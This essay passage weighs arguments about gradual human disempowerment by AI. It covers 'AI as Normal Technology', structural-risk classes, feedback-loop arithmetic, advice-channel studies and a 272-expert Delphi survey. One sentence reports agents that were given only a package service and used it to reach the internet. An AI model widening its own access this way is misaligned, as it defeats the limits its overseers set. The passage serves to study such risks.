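In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but people learned to manage. They reject the idea that AI will overtake its makers. In slides with the same title, Narayanan describes three stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and during diffusion people first try the products and then adapt their lives and work to them. There is a big gap between models and products, and tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. Each stage takes time, during which people can notice and correct problems.

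Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people should focus on controlling power rather than intelligence. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. If so, institutions would still need people, and the implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would partly survive.

The focus on power is sound. In the purchasing example, a limit on total spending would have worked however clever the agents were. But access is hard to control when a system can gain more of it by itself. OpenAI's agents had access only to a package service, and they used it to reach the internet.

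The claim about slow adoption is more open to dispute. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that a gradual impact does not make AI continuous with past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. Its author nevertheless thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, though for nearly the opposite reasons. The speed of adoption also varies widely between organisations. An AI company's staff may use a model before the public has heard of it, while a hospital may need years to change its records system.

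Kulveit and colleagues already assume a gradual process, so slow adoption doesn't refute them. It gives people more time to respond, but it changes the outcome only if they use that time or if some human work remains necessary. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* questions whether any will. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is unclear what they would move to when machines replace brains as well. They could supervise AI, but only for as long as they do it better than another AI would.

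*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios assume technological progress will continue without interruption. A war, a financial crisis or a political revolt could interrupt it. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends present trends for decades. However, an interruption might not restore what people had already lost. A country that had closed its training colleges and dismissed its tax officials would struggle to take the work back.

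### What kind of feedback loop?

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, offers a way to classify such processes. He calls a risk structural when it arises from the way AI interacts with society, including its incentives and inequalities of power, instead of from a single accident or attack. Fossil fuels are his historical parallel. Nobody who built the first coal-fired power plants intended to change the climate or to supply the armies of the Second World War. Kilian divides structural risks by what comes first:

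| Class | Kilian's example | In the tax chain |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural cause: social pressure leads to a danger from AI | A race pushes a developer to release an untested model | Competition pushes firms to replace workers |
| Antecedent AI system cause: the technology leads to a change in society | Social media algorithms shift public opinion | AI becomes able to do the jobs that paid most of the taxes |
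| Deleterious feedback loop: each change makes the next one worse | Distrust over autonomous weapons raises tensions and speeds up their development | AI companies use their profits to win laws that increase those profits |

The classes overlap, and Kilian acknowledges this by calling the scheme a chicken-and-egg problem. For instance, he lists the delegation of decisions to AI as a structural cause, but also describes a feedback loop in which a system's outputs can become its next inputs and narrow people's choices. The scheme still helps in deciding where to act. A rule that binds all firms addresses competition, a limit on what a system may do addresses the technology, and restrictions on lobbying would break the loop in the last row.

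*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) distinguishes loops that accelerate a change from loops that stabilise a system. It also includes buffers and time lags, which affect how soon anyone sees the result. In the tax chain, unemployment might make voters angry enough to elect a government that would slow automation by taxing it. A stabilising loop like this can fail if it takes five years to act and the accelerating loop takes two.

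Even an accelerating loop may come to a halt. Suppose that each loss of influence causes a further loss g times as large. If g is below 1, the losses add up to a limit:

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − g)

With g = 0.5, a first loss of 10 points levels off at a total loss of 20. With g = 1.1, each round does more damage than the last, until people have no points left. (The scale is invented, and nobody knows the real g.) In their analysis of AI catastrophes, Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that reinforcing effects may remain bounded, so an analyst has to establish their direction and strength for each system.

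Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that losses spread from one system to another, so that g is above zero. They do not show that it is above 1, and they list the search for tipping points as an open question. Their conclusion that the process could become irreversible is therefore a serious possibility that has yet to be established. A loss could also become permanent with a smaller g, if people could no longer rebuild the institutions they had lost.

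Similar reasoning appears in arguments about a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a breakdown in communications can hinder emergency services, which delays repairs and prolongs the breakdown. AI is especially worrying here if it also damages the ability to monitor and respond to crises. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss, extends the idea over years, with many smaller harms from AI weakening a society until some event makes it collapse. People can see that things are going wrong in a polycrisis, but gradual disempowerment is harder to recognise because it could happen while trains run on time and incomes rise.

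### From one user to a whole society

Researchers have begun to look for the process on a smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for what it calls situational disempowerment. A user loses power in this sense if the exchange distorts her picture of reality, or leads her to make value judgements that aren't really hers or to act against her own values. Following a model's advice, for example on where to eat, doesn't count by itself. But a user may lose something important if she accepts a model's false account of a quarrel with her sister.

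The study connects this to society through competition. If teams of people and AI produce work that reflects people's values less well than purely human teams do, but produce it more cheaply, the mixed teams will outcompete the human ones and more of the economy will move away from what people want. Both conditions are testable. Evidence of harm in individual conversations supports only the first, and the harm Kulveit and colleagues describe would be more permanent and widespread than anything a single conversation can show.

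*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the central loop mathematically. In the model, an AI can only give advice, and it optimises something other than its user's power. The user's reliance on the AI can change over time, and the advice can affect how it changes. The AI's influence can therefore grow without any new permissions, which helps explain why confining it to giving advice may not be enough. The model shows what follows from its assumptions, but researchers would still have to measure how quickly real users come to rely on advice.

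### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then change their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

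Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones.

The experts rated power centralisation among the most serious risks. They gave it an average 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new safeguards (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) and 11% with new safeguards, making it one of only five risks that stayed above 10%. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. One participant said the risk persists because the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its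 benefits.

Loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI, was not among the five most severe risks. All 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with safeguards, and only five exceeded 10%, so its chance must have been between 5% and 10%. This is weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Five years is a short time for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster becoming catastrophic than a slow social change.

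The 18% also covers outcomes other than a small group seizing power. The study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of benefits. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or brought about something like the global collapse of democracy. An expert who expected a few companies to overcharge their customers by more than $100 billion could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a worldwide dictatorship.

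The sample may also lean towards pessimism. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and in earlier forecasting studies specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than experienced forecasters did. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work, so the fall from 18% to 11% reflects a general belief that safeguards help. Each expert may have had different safeguards in mind.

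Direct measurements would be more informative than more opinions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the share of the most widely consumed content that is still made by people, and the complexity of new laws. Governments could start with the share of their revenue that comes from taxes on wages, which they already know.
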